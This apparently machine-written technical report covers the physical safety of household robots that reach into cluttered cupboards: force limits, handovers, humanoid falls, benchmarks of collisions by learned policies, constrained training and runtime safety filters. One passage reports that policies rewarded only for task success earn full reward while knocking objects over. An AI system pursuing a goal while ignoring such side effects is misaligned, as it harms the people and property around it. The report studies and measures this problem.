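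ISO/TS 15066 allows a steady force of up to 140 newtons on a person's hand. It also limits the pressure to between 190 and 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the part of the hand. Both limits double for a brief impact. The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure became painful.

The permitted speed follows from the energy of the collision. ISO/TS 15066 treats the hand as a mass of 0.6 kilograms with a spring of 75,000 newtons per metre in front of it. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, then

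½*mv*² = *F*² / 2*k*, so *v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the spring's stiffness and *m* is the combined effective mass, given by

1/*m* = 1/*m*_hand + 1/*m*_robot

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. An arm with 6 kilograms of moving parts and an empty gripper therefore has an effective mass of 3 kilograms. For contact with a person's 0.6-kilogram hand, *m* is 0.5 kilograms, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.5 × 75,000), or about 1.45 metres per second.

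A hand against a rigid wall can't recoil, so *m* becomes the robot's full effective mass. The table applies the 280-newton limit to both cases, each with an empty gripper and with a 2.27-kilogram item, the heaviest that Amazon's Vulcan picking robot handles.

| Contact | Effective mass *m* | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand, empty gripper | 0.50 kg | 1.45 m/s |
| Free hand, gripper holding 2.27 kg | 0.54 kg | 1.39 m/s |
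| Trapped hand, empty gripper | 3.00 kg | 0.59 m/s |
| Trapped hand, gripper holding 2.27 kg | 5.27 kg | 0.45 m/s |

A heavy payload makes little difference when the robot hits a free hand, which is light enough to move away, but much more when the hand is trapped. A cupboard has many surfaces that could trap a hand, so the lower speeds apply there. Those speeds account only for the initial impact. The force must then drop to 140 newtons, which a stiff, position-controlled arm of the kind described earlier would exceed if its commanded position were 1.5 centimetres beyond the point of contact.

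### What the limits leave out

The force limit offers little protection against sharp objects. On a contact area of 0.1 square centimetres, such as the corner of a metal box, the strictest pressure limit for a brief impact to the hand allows only 38 newtons. By the same formula, this would limit the arm's speed to 0.20 metres per second near a free hand and 0.08 near a trapped one.

Even this calculation goes beyond the evidence. Kirschner and colleagues note that the standard's thresholds are based on blunt contacts of at least 1 square centimetre, and that the standards advise avoiding edges and corners altogether. They suggest a speed of 0.5 metres per second, much higher than 0.08, partly because they aimed to prevent open wounds, while the standard is meant to prevent pain. Neither speed limit is a good substitute for covering a knife's blade.

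The limits also apply only to contact with the robot and its load, not to contact with objects the robot knocks down. If the one-kilogram jar from the earlier example fell 1.5 metres onto a free hand, the formula would give a force of about 900 newtons, more than three times the limit for a brief impact. ISO/TS 15066 has no limits for feet, where many falling objects land.

Separation monitoring protects people from falling objects only by chance. In the worked example, a person who keeps walking may end up 25 centimetres from the stopped gripper. An object that slips out during a hard stop could easily land on that person's foot. To protect against this, the zone would have to cover everywhere an object might land.

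Both methods come from a standard for industry. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part for robot manufacturers does not apply to household products or to service robots that the public can reach. The pain tests on healthy adults are also of little use for judging the risk to a child who puts a hand in the cupboard.

### Handing an object to a person

A handover requires the robot and the person to be much closer than separation monitoring normally allows. The robot must either stand still while the person approaches or move slowly enough to meet the force limits. Standing still is usually better for the last few centimetres, because the person can then decide when to make contact. The robot should hold a mug upright with its handle towards the person, and a knife with its blade away from them.

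When a robot hands a person a mug, both hold it for a moment, and the robot carries less of the weight as the person lifts. A simple rule is to open the gripper when the robot's share drops below a fifth of the weight, or about 0.7 newtons for the empty mug. In Brouwer and colleagues' cabinet tests, the joint-torque estimate was too coarse to detect this, but the touch sensors were sensitive enough.

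If the robot lets go too early, the mug falls. The measured load can drop even when nobody has a secure hold, for example if someone bumps the mug from below. It also drops when the arm accelerates downwards. At 5 metres per second squared, the mug seems to weigh half as much. The robot can reduce these errors by ignoring the load while its arm is moving, waiting until the load has stayed low for a fraction of a second, and checking with a camera that fingers are around the mug.

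However, each check adds a delay, and people tend to pull harder when a gripper doesn't let go. Suppose the person is pulling with 10 newtons when the gripper opens. The mug and a 0.6-kilogram hand have a combined mass of 0.95 kilograms, so they accelerate away from the gripper at about 10.5 metres per second squared, roughly four times what the level glass in the earlier example could undergo without spilling. A late release could therefore spill tea over the person's hand even if nobody drops the mug.

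The robot can avoid a sudden release by loosening its grip as its share of the weight falls, much as people do. The minimum force for the dry, empty mug drops from 3.4 newtons per pad to 1.7 once the person carries half its weight. If the robot always grips 50% harder than this minimum, the force falls from 5.1 to 2.6 newtons, and the person can then slide the mug out with a gentle pull. If the person changes their mind, the load rises again and the robot tightens its grip. This works only if the robot reacts before the mug slips.

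No gripper setting is safe for every object or every fault. A gripper that stays closed when the power fails won't drop a glass, but it also won't release a trapped finger. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 rules for grippers dealt mainly with loss of power and keeping hold of the load. The 2025 edition adds a separate list of hazards for grippers and other tools. For handovers, a sensible design would keep the grip force too low to injure a finger and let the person open the gripper by hand.

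### When stopping makes a robot fall

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually lock its brakes and stay where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a humanoid called Digit. Its *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier model with an external safety controller that could make the robot fall if communication failed. The company later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, in which a machine comes to a controlled halt before its power goes off. Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

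In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

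Lowering itself makes sense because a standing robot of this size can do a lot of damage if it falls. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres up, a fall to the floor releases more than 1,100 joules, over 75 times the energy of the falling jar. It could also hit someone nearly 2 metres away, or farther if its arms were stretched out, so a separation distance based only on the robot's braking distance would be too short.

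If the robot took two seconds to lower itself, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, five times the 0.64 metres in the fixed-arm example. The robot would have to start lowering itself earlier or rely on being stable throughout the movement.

Clutter also makes it harder for the robot to lower its body safely when a person appears. If its hand is behind a mug, the movement could drag the hand down across the shelf and pull the objects in front of it onto the floor. The robot would have to withdraw its hand first or keep it still while its legs bend. It may be carrying a load of up to 22.7 kilograms, which changes its balance and could fall separately from the robot.

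Agility says it aims for "cooperative safety", meaning that people and robots share a space but stay a safe distance apart. That would let a person walk past Digit 5 while it works, but doesn't cover taking a mug from its hand. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance, is still in preparation. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research on humanoids has been slow to adopt key safety standards.

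Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base can usually stay upright without power. It is probably the safer design for taking objects from shelves on a flat floor.

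## Training learned policies to leave other objects undisturbed

The speed, force and distance limits in ISO 10218 protect people, but not a glass beside the mug the robot is reaching for. If a learned policy controls the arm, the glass is safe only if the policy has learned to avoid it or another program intervenes. The two usual ways of training a policy don't measure what happens to objects other than the target.

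In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, training minimises the squared difference between the policy's movement and the demonstrator's, added up over every step *t*:

loss = Σ |*a*_policy(*t*) − *a*_demo(*t*)|²

Two errors can add the same amount to the training loss even when only one of them causes a collision. If the demonstrator's hand passes two centimetres to the left of a glass, a policy that strays two centimetres further left misses the glass by four centimetres, while one that strays two centimetres to the right hits it.

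In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from a reward, which is often given only for completing the task. The policy then gets the full reward even if the robot knocks a cup onto the floor along the way.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated household robots to avoid damaging the objects around them. A video on the project page shows a robot without this training searching for a bowl. It pushes a cooler, scatters billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm. The run still counts as a success by the usual measure because the robot ends up holding the bowl.

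*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often learned policies behave unsafely by adding safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks. It tested 24 policies and counted a run as unsafe if, for example, a non-target object moved more than 5 millimetres, a contact exceeded 200 newtons, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees. On LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks, 15 policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning completed more than 90% of their runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchens of RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs failed at least one safety check.

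Some of those tasks may be impossible to complete within the rules. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy was unsafe. More training might not help there, and the designers may need to change the task or the limit.

### Eighty household tasks with obstacles in the way

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested policies in much denser clutter. They built 80 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, set in an office, a study and two kitchens. Sixty tasks need a single skill, such as taking an apple out of a sink. The other 20 combine two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it again.

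Each task has a clean version and a cluttered version with 6 to 15 obstacles. About 70% of the obstacles are tall, such as bottles, plant pots and trophies. The software places the obstacles at least five centimetres apart in the space the arm passes through during a standard demonstration, so the robot has to go around them.

Li and colleagues count a collision if a non-target object moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. They then calculate the collision-free success rate, which they call the hard success rate:

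collision-free success rate = average of *G*(1 − *C*)

Here *G* is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 if there was a collision and 0 otherwise. A run therefore counts only if the robot completed the task without a collision.

Researchers trained three vision-language-action models on the same 16,000 demonstrations, half of which included obstacles. They then ran each model 1,600 times in clean scenes and 1,600 times in cluttered ones.

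| Model | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, cluttered | Runs that disturbed an object, clean | Runs that disturbed an object, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 48% | 3% | 27% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 33% | 3% | 37% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 28% | 3% | 35% |

In clutter, about one in five of π0.5's successful runs involved a collision, as did about three in ten of the other models'. Collisions were more common in failed runs, occurring in about half of π0.5's failures in clutter.

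The larger kitchen, with a refrigerator and deep cabinets, is the setting most like a full cupboard. When that kitchen was cluttered, π0.5 completed 65% of its runs, but only 39% without a collision. This means that 40% of its completed runs disturbed an object or pressed too hard on the furniture.

With six obstacles, π0.5's collision-free success rate was 16 percentage points lower than in clean scenes, and its collision rate roughly tripled. Performance was only slightly worse with 15 obstacles. Li and colleagues did not test scenes with one to five obstacles, so much of the drop could come from the first one or two.

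Collisions were also more common in longer tasks. Across clean and cluttered scenes, π0.5 had a collision in 19% of single-skill runs and 32% of multi-skill runs. All of the increase came from failed runs. As small errors build up, the robot ends up in situations unlike its training data, where it becomes worse at both doing the task and avoiding obstacles.

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the appearance of the scene. Indirect or wordy instructions, such as asking for "the baked item" instead of the bread, lowered success by 6 to 8 points and raised the collision rate by up to 5 points. Blurred images and changed lighting had little effect. A robot asked for "the thing I drink tea from" may therefore be slightly more likely to hit neighbouring glasses.

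### What counts as harm

Several other test suites measure safety, but they draw the line in different places.

| Test suite | What counts as harm | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboPRO | A non-target object moves over 1 cm or turns over 0.1 rad, or sustained force on furniture exceeds 10 N | The run no longer counts as collision-free |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Includes a non-target object moving over 5 mm, or a contact over 200 N | Success and safety get separate scores |
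| LIBERO-Safety | Any breach of the task's safety rules, such as hitting an obstacle | The run stops and counts as a failure |
| VLA-Arena | Any breach of the rules written into each task | A cost builds up during the run |

Safety rates from different benchmark suites are not comparable, because the suites can judge the same contact differently. If the robot slides a glass 7 millimetres, the run is collision-free in RoboPRO but unsafe in SafeVLA-Bench. If it leans on a cupboard door with 50 newtons of force, the run counts as a collision in RoboPRO but as safe in SafeVLA-Bench.

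Li and colleagues criticise earlier suites for treating a 2-millimetre nudge of a cup the same as knocking it off the table. Their own measure avoids that but still treats a 1.1-centimetre slide the same as a fall. It would also miss the arm squeezing a glass against a wall without moving the glass, because the force limit covers only furniture.

The 2025 test suite VLA-Arena has 170 tasks, including five groups devoted to safety. Li and colleagues consider its clutter too sparse to affect the arm's path much. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERO-Safety* that suites like it test mainly simple, inanimate obstacles on a table. Both teams have competing test suites, but they identify conditions that matter in a shared kitchen.

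Cui and colleagues' 75 tasks include reaching past a simulated human hand that is holding an object. π0.5 did best overall of the eight policies they tested. It succeeded in 55% of runs when the hand was still, 59% when the hand moved, and 51% when both the object and the hand's posture were new. OpenVLA, an older model, never succeeded when the hand was still or when the object and posture were new.

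Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied household tasks in *How VLAs (really) work in open-world environments*. Li and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that success rates can be substantially lower when the evaluation accounts for safety.

All the rates in these comparisons come from simulation. Fan and colleagues warn that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate, because their simulator calculates contact only once per time step and smooths out short, hard knocks. The simulations also don't show whether a real glass would have chipped when the simulated one moved a centimetre.

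### Are more capable policies safer?

In RoboPRO, π0.5 was the most successful model in clutter and also the safest, with fewer collisions than X-VLA at every obstacle count. Li and colleagues conclude that skill and collision avoidance do not conflict. However, π0 completed more tasks than X-VLA and collided in more of its cluttered runs (45% compared with 39%). The comparison covers only three models, so π0.5's lead on both measures could easily be a coincidence.

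Fan and colleagues found little sign that more successful policies were safer in the RoboCasa-365 kitchens. In one group of five policies, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. The most successful policy therefore had the most unsafe successes, in 38% of its runs.

The training data is one likely reason for the difference. Li and colleagues trained every model on the same demonstrations, many of which steer around obstacles, so a model that copied them better would also avoid more collisions. Fan and colleagues tested policies as their developers had released them, and note that nothing in current training penalises an unsafe path to the goal. A more skilled policy is probably safer only if the demonstrations it copies are safe.

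### Demonstrations with and without obstacles

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the training data directly. They trained π0.5 on four sets of demonstrations, all produced by a motion planner that avoids obstacles, and compared the results on 12 tasks of medium difficulty.

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
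| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| 8,000 of each | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

The policy trained only in clean scenes did poorly in clutter. Training only in clutter more than doubled both scores in cluttered scenes, and the policy still completed two-thirds of the tasks in clean scenes, though it had not trained in any. Training sets that mixed clean and cluttered scenes gave the best overall success. The differences in collision-free success between the three sets that included clutter are small and could be due to chance.

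Training on cluttered demonstrations mainly helped the robot finish the task, so it had many more collision-free successes. The share of successes in clutter that were collision-free barely changed, at about 66% for the policy trained only on clean demonstrations and 66% to 72% for the other three.

Adding more demonstrations of the same kind helps less. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on either 50 or 500 collision-free demonstrations per task and tested it on reaching past unfamiliar objects with a simulated hand. With 500 demonstrations instead of 50, the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%, and the success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. The motion planner that generated the demonstrations succeeded in 87% of runs without any collisions, but it had exact information about the scene.

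Only about a fifth of the failures in that test by the policy trained on more data were collisions. Cui and colleagues report that policies often failed without touching anything they shouldn't. Some stopped, wavered until time ran out, or twisted the arm into a position it couldn't continue from. Others cleanly picked up the wrong object. These failures are much less harmful than breaking a glass, but they mean that a robot can have a low collision rate while getting little done.

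The policy seemed to learn more than a fixed detour. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a scene, it went straight to the target instead of repeating the curved path from its demonstrations. But rearranging the objects raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%.

A policy trained only on safe demonstrations sees no examples of unsafe movements to avoid, a limitation that Cui and colleagues acknowledge in their data. To learn from unsafe movements, a policy needs some signal that they were harmful.

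### Rewards, costs and a limit

The simplest signal is a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward each time the robot causes harm. The designer has to guess a penalty large enough to deter the robot from knocking things over, but not so large that the robot stands still.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the guess by keeping harm separate from the reward. Each run has a total reward for doing the task and a total cost for the harm it causes. If *J*_r is the average reward, *J*_c the average cost and *b* a limit on that cost, training aims to

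maximise *J*_r while keeping *J*_c ≤ *b*

The software does this with a multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price for harm. The policy learns to maximise *J*_r − λ*J*_c. After each round of training, the software updates the price:

new λ = λ + α(*J*_c − *b*)

where α sets how fast the price changes, and λ can't go below zero. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

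Suppose a shortcut past a shelf of glasses adds 0.2 to the reward but knocks over one glass, at a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, the shortcut still gains 0.1 after the penalty, so the policy learns to take it. If this keeps the average cost above the limit, λ keeps rising, and once it passes 0.2, the longer route is better.

SafeVLA applies this to a simulated robot with wheels and one arm. The training scenes come from a collection of 150,000 computer-generated homes. The robot incurs a cost for five kinds of harm:

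- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something it saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects close to the one it is handling
- making a precariously balanced object fall
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The table compares three versions of the same starting policy after further training. The cost is the average total per run.

| Task | Reward for success only | Fixed penalty for harm | SafeVLA |
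|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% success, cost 12.4 | 75% success, cost 4.8 | 87% success, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91% success, cost 7.1 | 92% success, cost 7.5 | 93% success, cost 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 61% success, cost 43.4 | 45% success, cost 18.2 | 64% success, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA had an 84% lower total cost than the policy trained only for success, and succeeded slightly more often. The fixed penalty made the robot safer on two tasks but less successful.

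The training scenes mattered as much as the method, because a robot can't learn to avoid knocking over glasses if its training scenes contain none. When Zhang and colleagues used simple one-room scenes without the added hazards, the measured cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty in the full scenes.

### What a limit on the average allows

Much of the improvement has little to do with disturbing objects. Corners and blind spots accounted for 11.5 of the 12.0 penalty points for the policy trained only for success. This is partly because a robot can incur ten points by leaning on a wall for ten time steps but may incur only one by knocking over a shelf of glasses.

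The results for objects were still good. The cost for disturbing fragile objects decreased from 0.25 to 0.025 per run, and the cost for making balanced objects fall decreased from 0.22 to 0.055. A separate count of everything that fell went from 0.68 per run to 0.19, a large reduction that still leaves nearly one fall for every five runs. The cost for touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065, but remained below the 0.22 measured before either policy had its further training.

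Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the success-only policy's violations, not at an acceptable amount of damage. Judging by the test results, that would be about 8.7 violations per run on the hardest task. SafeVLA's average of 8.1 is within that limit, but few owners would accept a robot that averaged eight violations every time it fetched something.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst runs are. With a limit of 2, a policy complies if nine runs cause no harm and the tenth has a cost of 20. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10 in the distribution they analysed, but the hardest task almost certainly still had some, because its average was 8.1.

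One proposed alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%, and to give more serious harm a higher cost. Both changes would better suit a robot reaching into a cupboard of glasses. Another weakness is that when harm develops over several steps, the training assigns the cost only to the last one. If the robot's elbow nudges a bottle and it falls two seconds later, the cost is assigned to the fall, and the policy has to learn that the nudge caused it.

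Even a stricter limit on the average disturbance to other objects would apply only during training, and the trained policy doesn't check each movement before the arm makes it. *VLSA* (2025) therefore argues for a separate filter that enforces hard limits while the robot runs.

### Other ways to train for safety

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the single penalty with two modes. A learned "critic" estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. If so, the policy learns to pursue the task. When the robot is close to losing that ability, the policy learns to get back to safety, without a competing task reward. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so nobody has to label each harmful moment by hand. Across five sets of tasks, safety penalties were 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

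*SafeDojo* (2026) also sets a limit on cost, but uses a world model to predict the harm a movement would cause. A policy that practises on predictions can make mistakes without breaking anything. However, the predictions have to include small disturbances, and Xie and colleagues' placement tests showed that the usual scoring of a world model easily misses them.

Fan and colleagues used a simpler method based on comparing runs. From 1,600 runs by π0.5, they formed 607 pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same scene and completed the task, but only one was safe. Training π0.5 to prefer the safe run raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repeats of the training, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A reward based only on task success could not have taught this preference, because both runs in a pair would have received the same score. After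 training, about one run in eleven was still unsafe, although the tabletop tasks were fairly easy.

### After something has fallen

A policy that avoids most accidents must still handle the ones that happen. If a glass tips over in front of the mug the robot is reaching for, the planned path may now pass through the glass, and following it could push the glass off the shelf.

Demonstrations rarely begin with a fallen glass, so a robot trained to imitate them gets little guidance on how to respond to one. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery from such mistakes by starting simulated household tasks just after something has gone wrong, such as a missed grasp or an object knocked over. The robot must notice the problem, correct it and continue, and it is scored from 0 to 100 on its progress on the task.

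Of 11 learned policies, InternVLA-A1.5 scored highest, at 23.2. π0.5 scored 20.3, and the other nine scored below 10. Mao and colleagues conclude that these policies mostly imitate what they have seen. Coding agents, which use a general-purpose AI model to write and revise control programs as the robot works, generally scored higher. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 44.2, while OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 22.0 alone and 38.6 when it could also use InternVLA-A1.5.

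The scores combine missed grasps with fallen objects, which are very different problems. A robot can often retry a missed grasp, but a fallen glass can roll. The scores also don't show whether the robot made matters worse while recovering.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues' TRACE, the policy that corrects a plan while pushing blocks, improved greatly once its training included its own mistakes, labelled with the best next movement. Adding examples with fallen and rolling objects, labelled the same way, could also help.

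When a robot can't complete its task, stopping is sometimes the safest response. Zhang and colleagues gave their robots tasks that were almost impossible to complete. The policy trained only for success kept colliding with things and received an average penalty of 71.7 per run. SafeVLA's average was 2.2, because it tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. Stopping would not be safe, however, if the robot's arm were the only thing keeping a glass on a shelf.

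### Results on real robots

Mao and colleagues repeated part of their test on a real AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, with 30 runs per task. Scores for ordinary handling tasks fell slightly from simulation to the real robot, from 35.8 to 33.0 for Codex with GPT-6 Astra and from 11.8 to 10.7 for InternVLA-A1.5. Recovery scores rose from 24.1 to 25.0 for Codex but fell from 20.8 to 15.0 for InternVLA-A1.5. The simulation was therefore a reasonable guide to which system would do better, though these scores measure progress rather than damage.

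*CLARO* (Kim, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with its robot arm retrieving the requested object in 88.8% of 80 real trials in cluttered scenes. CLARO uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between ready-made skills instead of training a policy. These skills include grasping an obstacle to remove it and pushing it aside with the closed gripper. The default push is 10 centimetres, which is usually harmless in the middle of a table but would push a glass off the front of a shelf. In simulation, the paper measures how well the robot finds and grasps the target, but does not count the other objects it disturbs.

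SafeVLA's evidence from real hardware consists of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues ran the policy on a two-armed robot that had to pick up an object. They report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates. The robot used separate software to turn camera images into object positions, so the test didn't show whether the policy could judge a crowded scene directly from images.

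Fan and colleagues counted unsafe successes on a real robot, a small arm called the SO-101. They checked videos of the runs for two kinds of harm and found at least one in 4 of the 26 runs in which the robot completed its task, or about 15%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 34%.

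## Overriding unsafe actions while the robot runs

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each movement a policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. It works while the arm is moving, unlike a limit on harm during training or a prediction of collapse before a pick.

The filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable. It must catch a tilting glass while the glass can still drop back onto its base, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. But if the filter intervenes too readily, the robot never reaches the mug.

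### Slowing down near an obstacle

One common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the limit of safety. For a hand approaching a glass, *h* can be the gap between them. The filter requires that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α sets how fast the gap may close. With α = 10 per second, a hand 5 centimetres from the glass may approach at up to 50 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres per second. The permitted speed shrinks to zero along with the gap, so the hand never touches the glass.

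The filter selects the movement closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet this condition. If the proposed movement already meets it, the filter changes nothing. Suppose the hand is 2 centimetres from the glass, and the policy proposes moving towards it at 30 centimetres per second and sideways at 15. The filter cuts the approach speed to 20 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The arm must also be able to brake hard enough, because a hand approaching at the maximum permitted speed has to decelerate at α times that speed. At 50 centimetres per second with α = 10, this is 5 metres per second squared, twice the deceleration that Parma and colleagues assumed in their separation example. Halving α would halve the required braking, but the hand would have to start slowing 10 centimetres from the glass, and in a full cupboard something is almost always that close.

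### Adding a barrier to a learned policy

*VLSA* applies this condition to the vision-language-action model π0.5, using a filter called AEGIS that works without retraining the model. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a picture of the scene to identify the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. Other software finds that obstacle in the image, measures its surface with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and *h* is roughly the gap between the two. Correcting a movement takes about a third of a millisecond.

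The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated LIBERO tasks with added obstacles, over 1,600 runs.

| Policy | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, hand cannot rotate | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, hand cannot rotate | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, hand can rotate | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, hand can rotate | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The robot completed more tasks with the filter, partly because it no longer knocked obstacles over in front of the target. On the longest tasks, however, the filter reduced the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3% when the hand could rotate. Avoiding an obstacle sometimes took the hand higher than it had usually been in π0.5's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically.

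*VLSA* includes a proof that the hand cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. In practice, when the hand could rotate, about three runs in ten still included a collision. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object or the software misjudged the obstacle's position. The software also discards the outermost 20% of measured points as likely errors, which can make the obstacle seem smaller than it is. On a mug, those points might include the handle.

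The filter protects only the hand, so the forearm or elbow can still hit something. It also guards against only one obstacle, but a cupboard holds many. The tests on a real robot consist of video comparisons without collision rates.

### Obstacles that move

Large vision-language models are too slow to run at every step, so filters that rely on them typically identify obstacles once, at the start. If someone then moves a glass, the filter keeps the robot's hand away from where the glass used to be.

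In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow step by using information from inside π0.5. One attention head, a small component of the network that weights different parts of the image, consistently gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to reach for. Their filter, KNOWS, reads these weights in less than a millisecond and treats every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly has the most weight, it treats them all as obstacles. A faster image-processing network tracks the objects' positions, and the check runs 20 times a second.

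The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, each taking 1.5 seconds to cross the robot's workspace along a set path. They compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. The table gives averages across four groups of tasks.

| Filter, with moving obstacles | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
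| None | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Obstacle position fixed at the start | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 26.9% | 55.8% |

The filter with the fixed position was barely better than no filter. When the obstacles stayed still, it had collisions in 21% of runs, compared with 27% for KNOWS, probably because it had exact positions and KNOWS had to estimate them from images.

KNOWS updates where each object is but keeps the shape it measured at the start, so it would treat a fallen bottle as still upright. Like AEGIS, it protects only the hand. Park and colleagues also simplified the barrier calculation and describe the result as a practical safety margin rather than a formal guarantee.

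Both filters are designed to prevent contact with obstacles, and KNOWS stops the robot if no movement is permitted. Some contact is often unavoidable in a full cupboard, so the robot needs a filter that intervenes only when contact would cause harm.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

Reachability analysis distinguishes the failure set from the doomed set. The failure set contains every state in which the harm has already happened, such as a glass lying on its side. The doomed set also includes every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

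To find the doomed set, engineers first define a margin *l*(*s*) for each state *s*, which is positive before failure and negative after it. They then calculate a value *V*(*s*) with the rule

*V*(*s*) = min( *l*(*s*), max over actions of *V*(next state) )

The maximum assumes the robot takes the best action available. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, so a later recovery can't cancel out a failure. If *V*(*s*) is negative, the robot can't avoid failure from state *s*.

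The glass from the earlier tipping example falls if it tilts more than about 27 degrees. Suppose it counts as fallen beyond 60 degrees, so the margin is 60 degrees minus the tilt. Suppose the robot can also withdraw its finger but can't reach round to catch the glass.

| Tilt | Margin *l* | Result of the best action | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60 | The glass stays upright | 60 |
| 20° | 40 | The glass drops back onto its base | 40 |
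| 40° | 20 | The glass falls anyway | −30 |
| 90° | −30 | The glass stays on its side | −30 |

At 40 degrees, the glass has not fallen and its margin is still positive, but its value is already negative. A filter based on *V* would let the robot tilt the glass to 20 degrees and intervene before it reached 27. If the robot had a second hand behind the glass, it might still be able to prevent a fall at 40 degrees.

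Calculating *V* exactly means storing a value for every combination of positions and speeds. If each position or speed can take 100 values, three of these quantities give a million combinations, and 12 give 10²⁴. An arm and a few objects easily exceed 12. The calculation also requires equations for how the objects move, which are hard to write for something like a half-open bag of flour.

### Learning the doomed set from images

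*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both the table of states and the equations with a world model. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images recognises latent states in which something has already fallen or spilled. Another network then learns *V* by trial and error inside the world model's predictions.

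This process also produces a backup policy, which chooses the action with the highest predicted value. While the robot runs, the world model predicts the result of the main policy's next action. If the predicted value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for that step.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter, which relied mainly on camera images, prevented a collision from 240 of the 250 starting points where one was avoidable. A learned filter given the car's exact position prevented a collision from 246.

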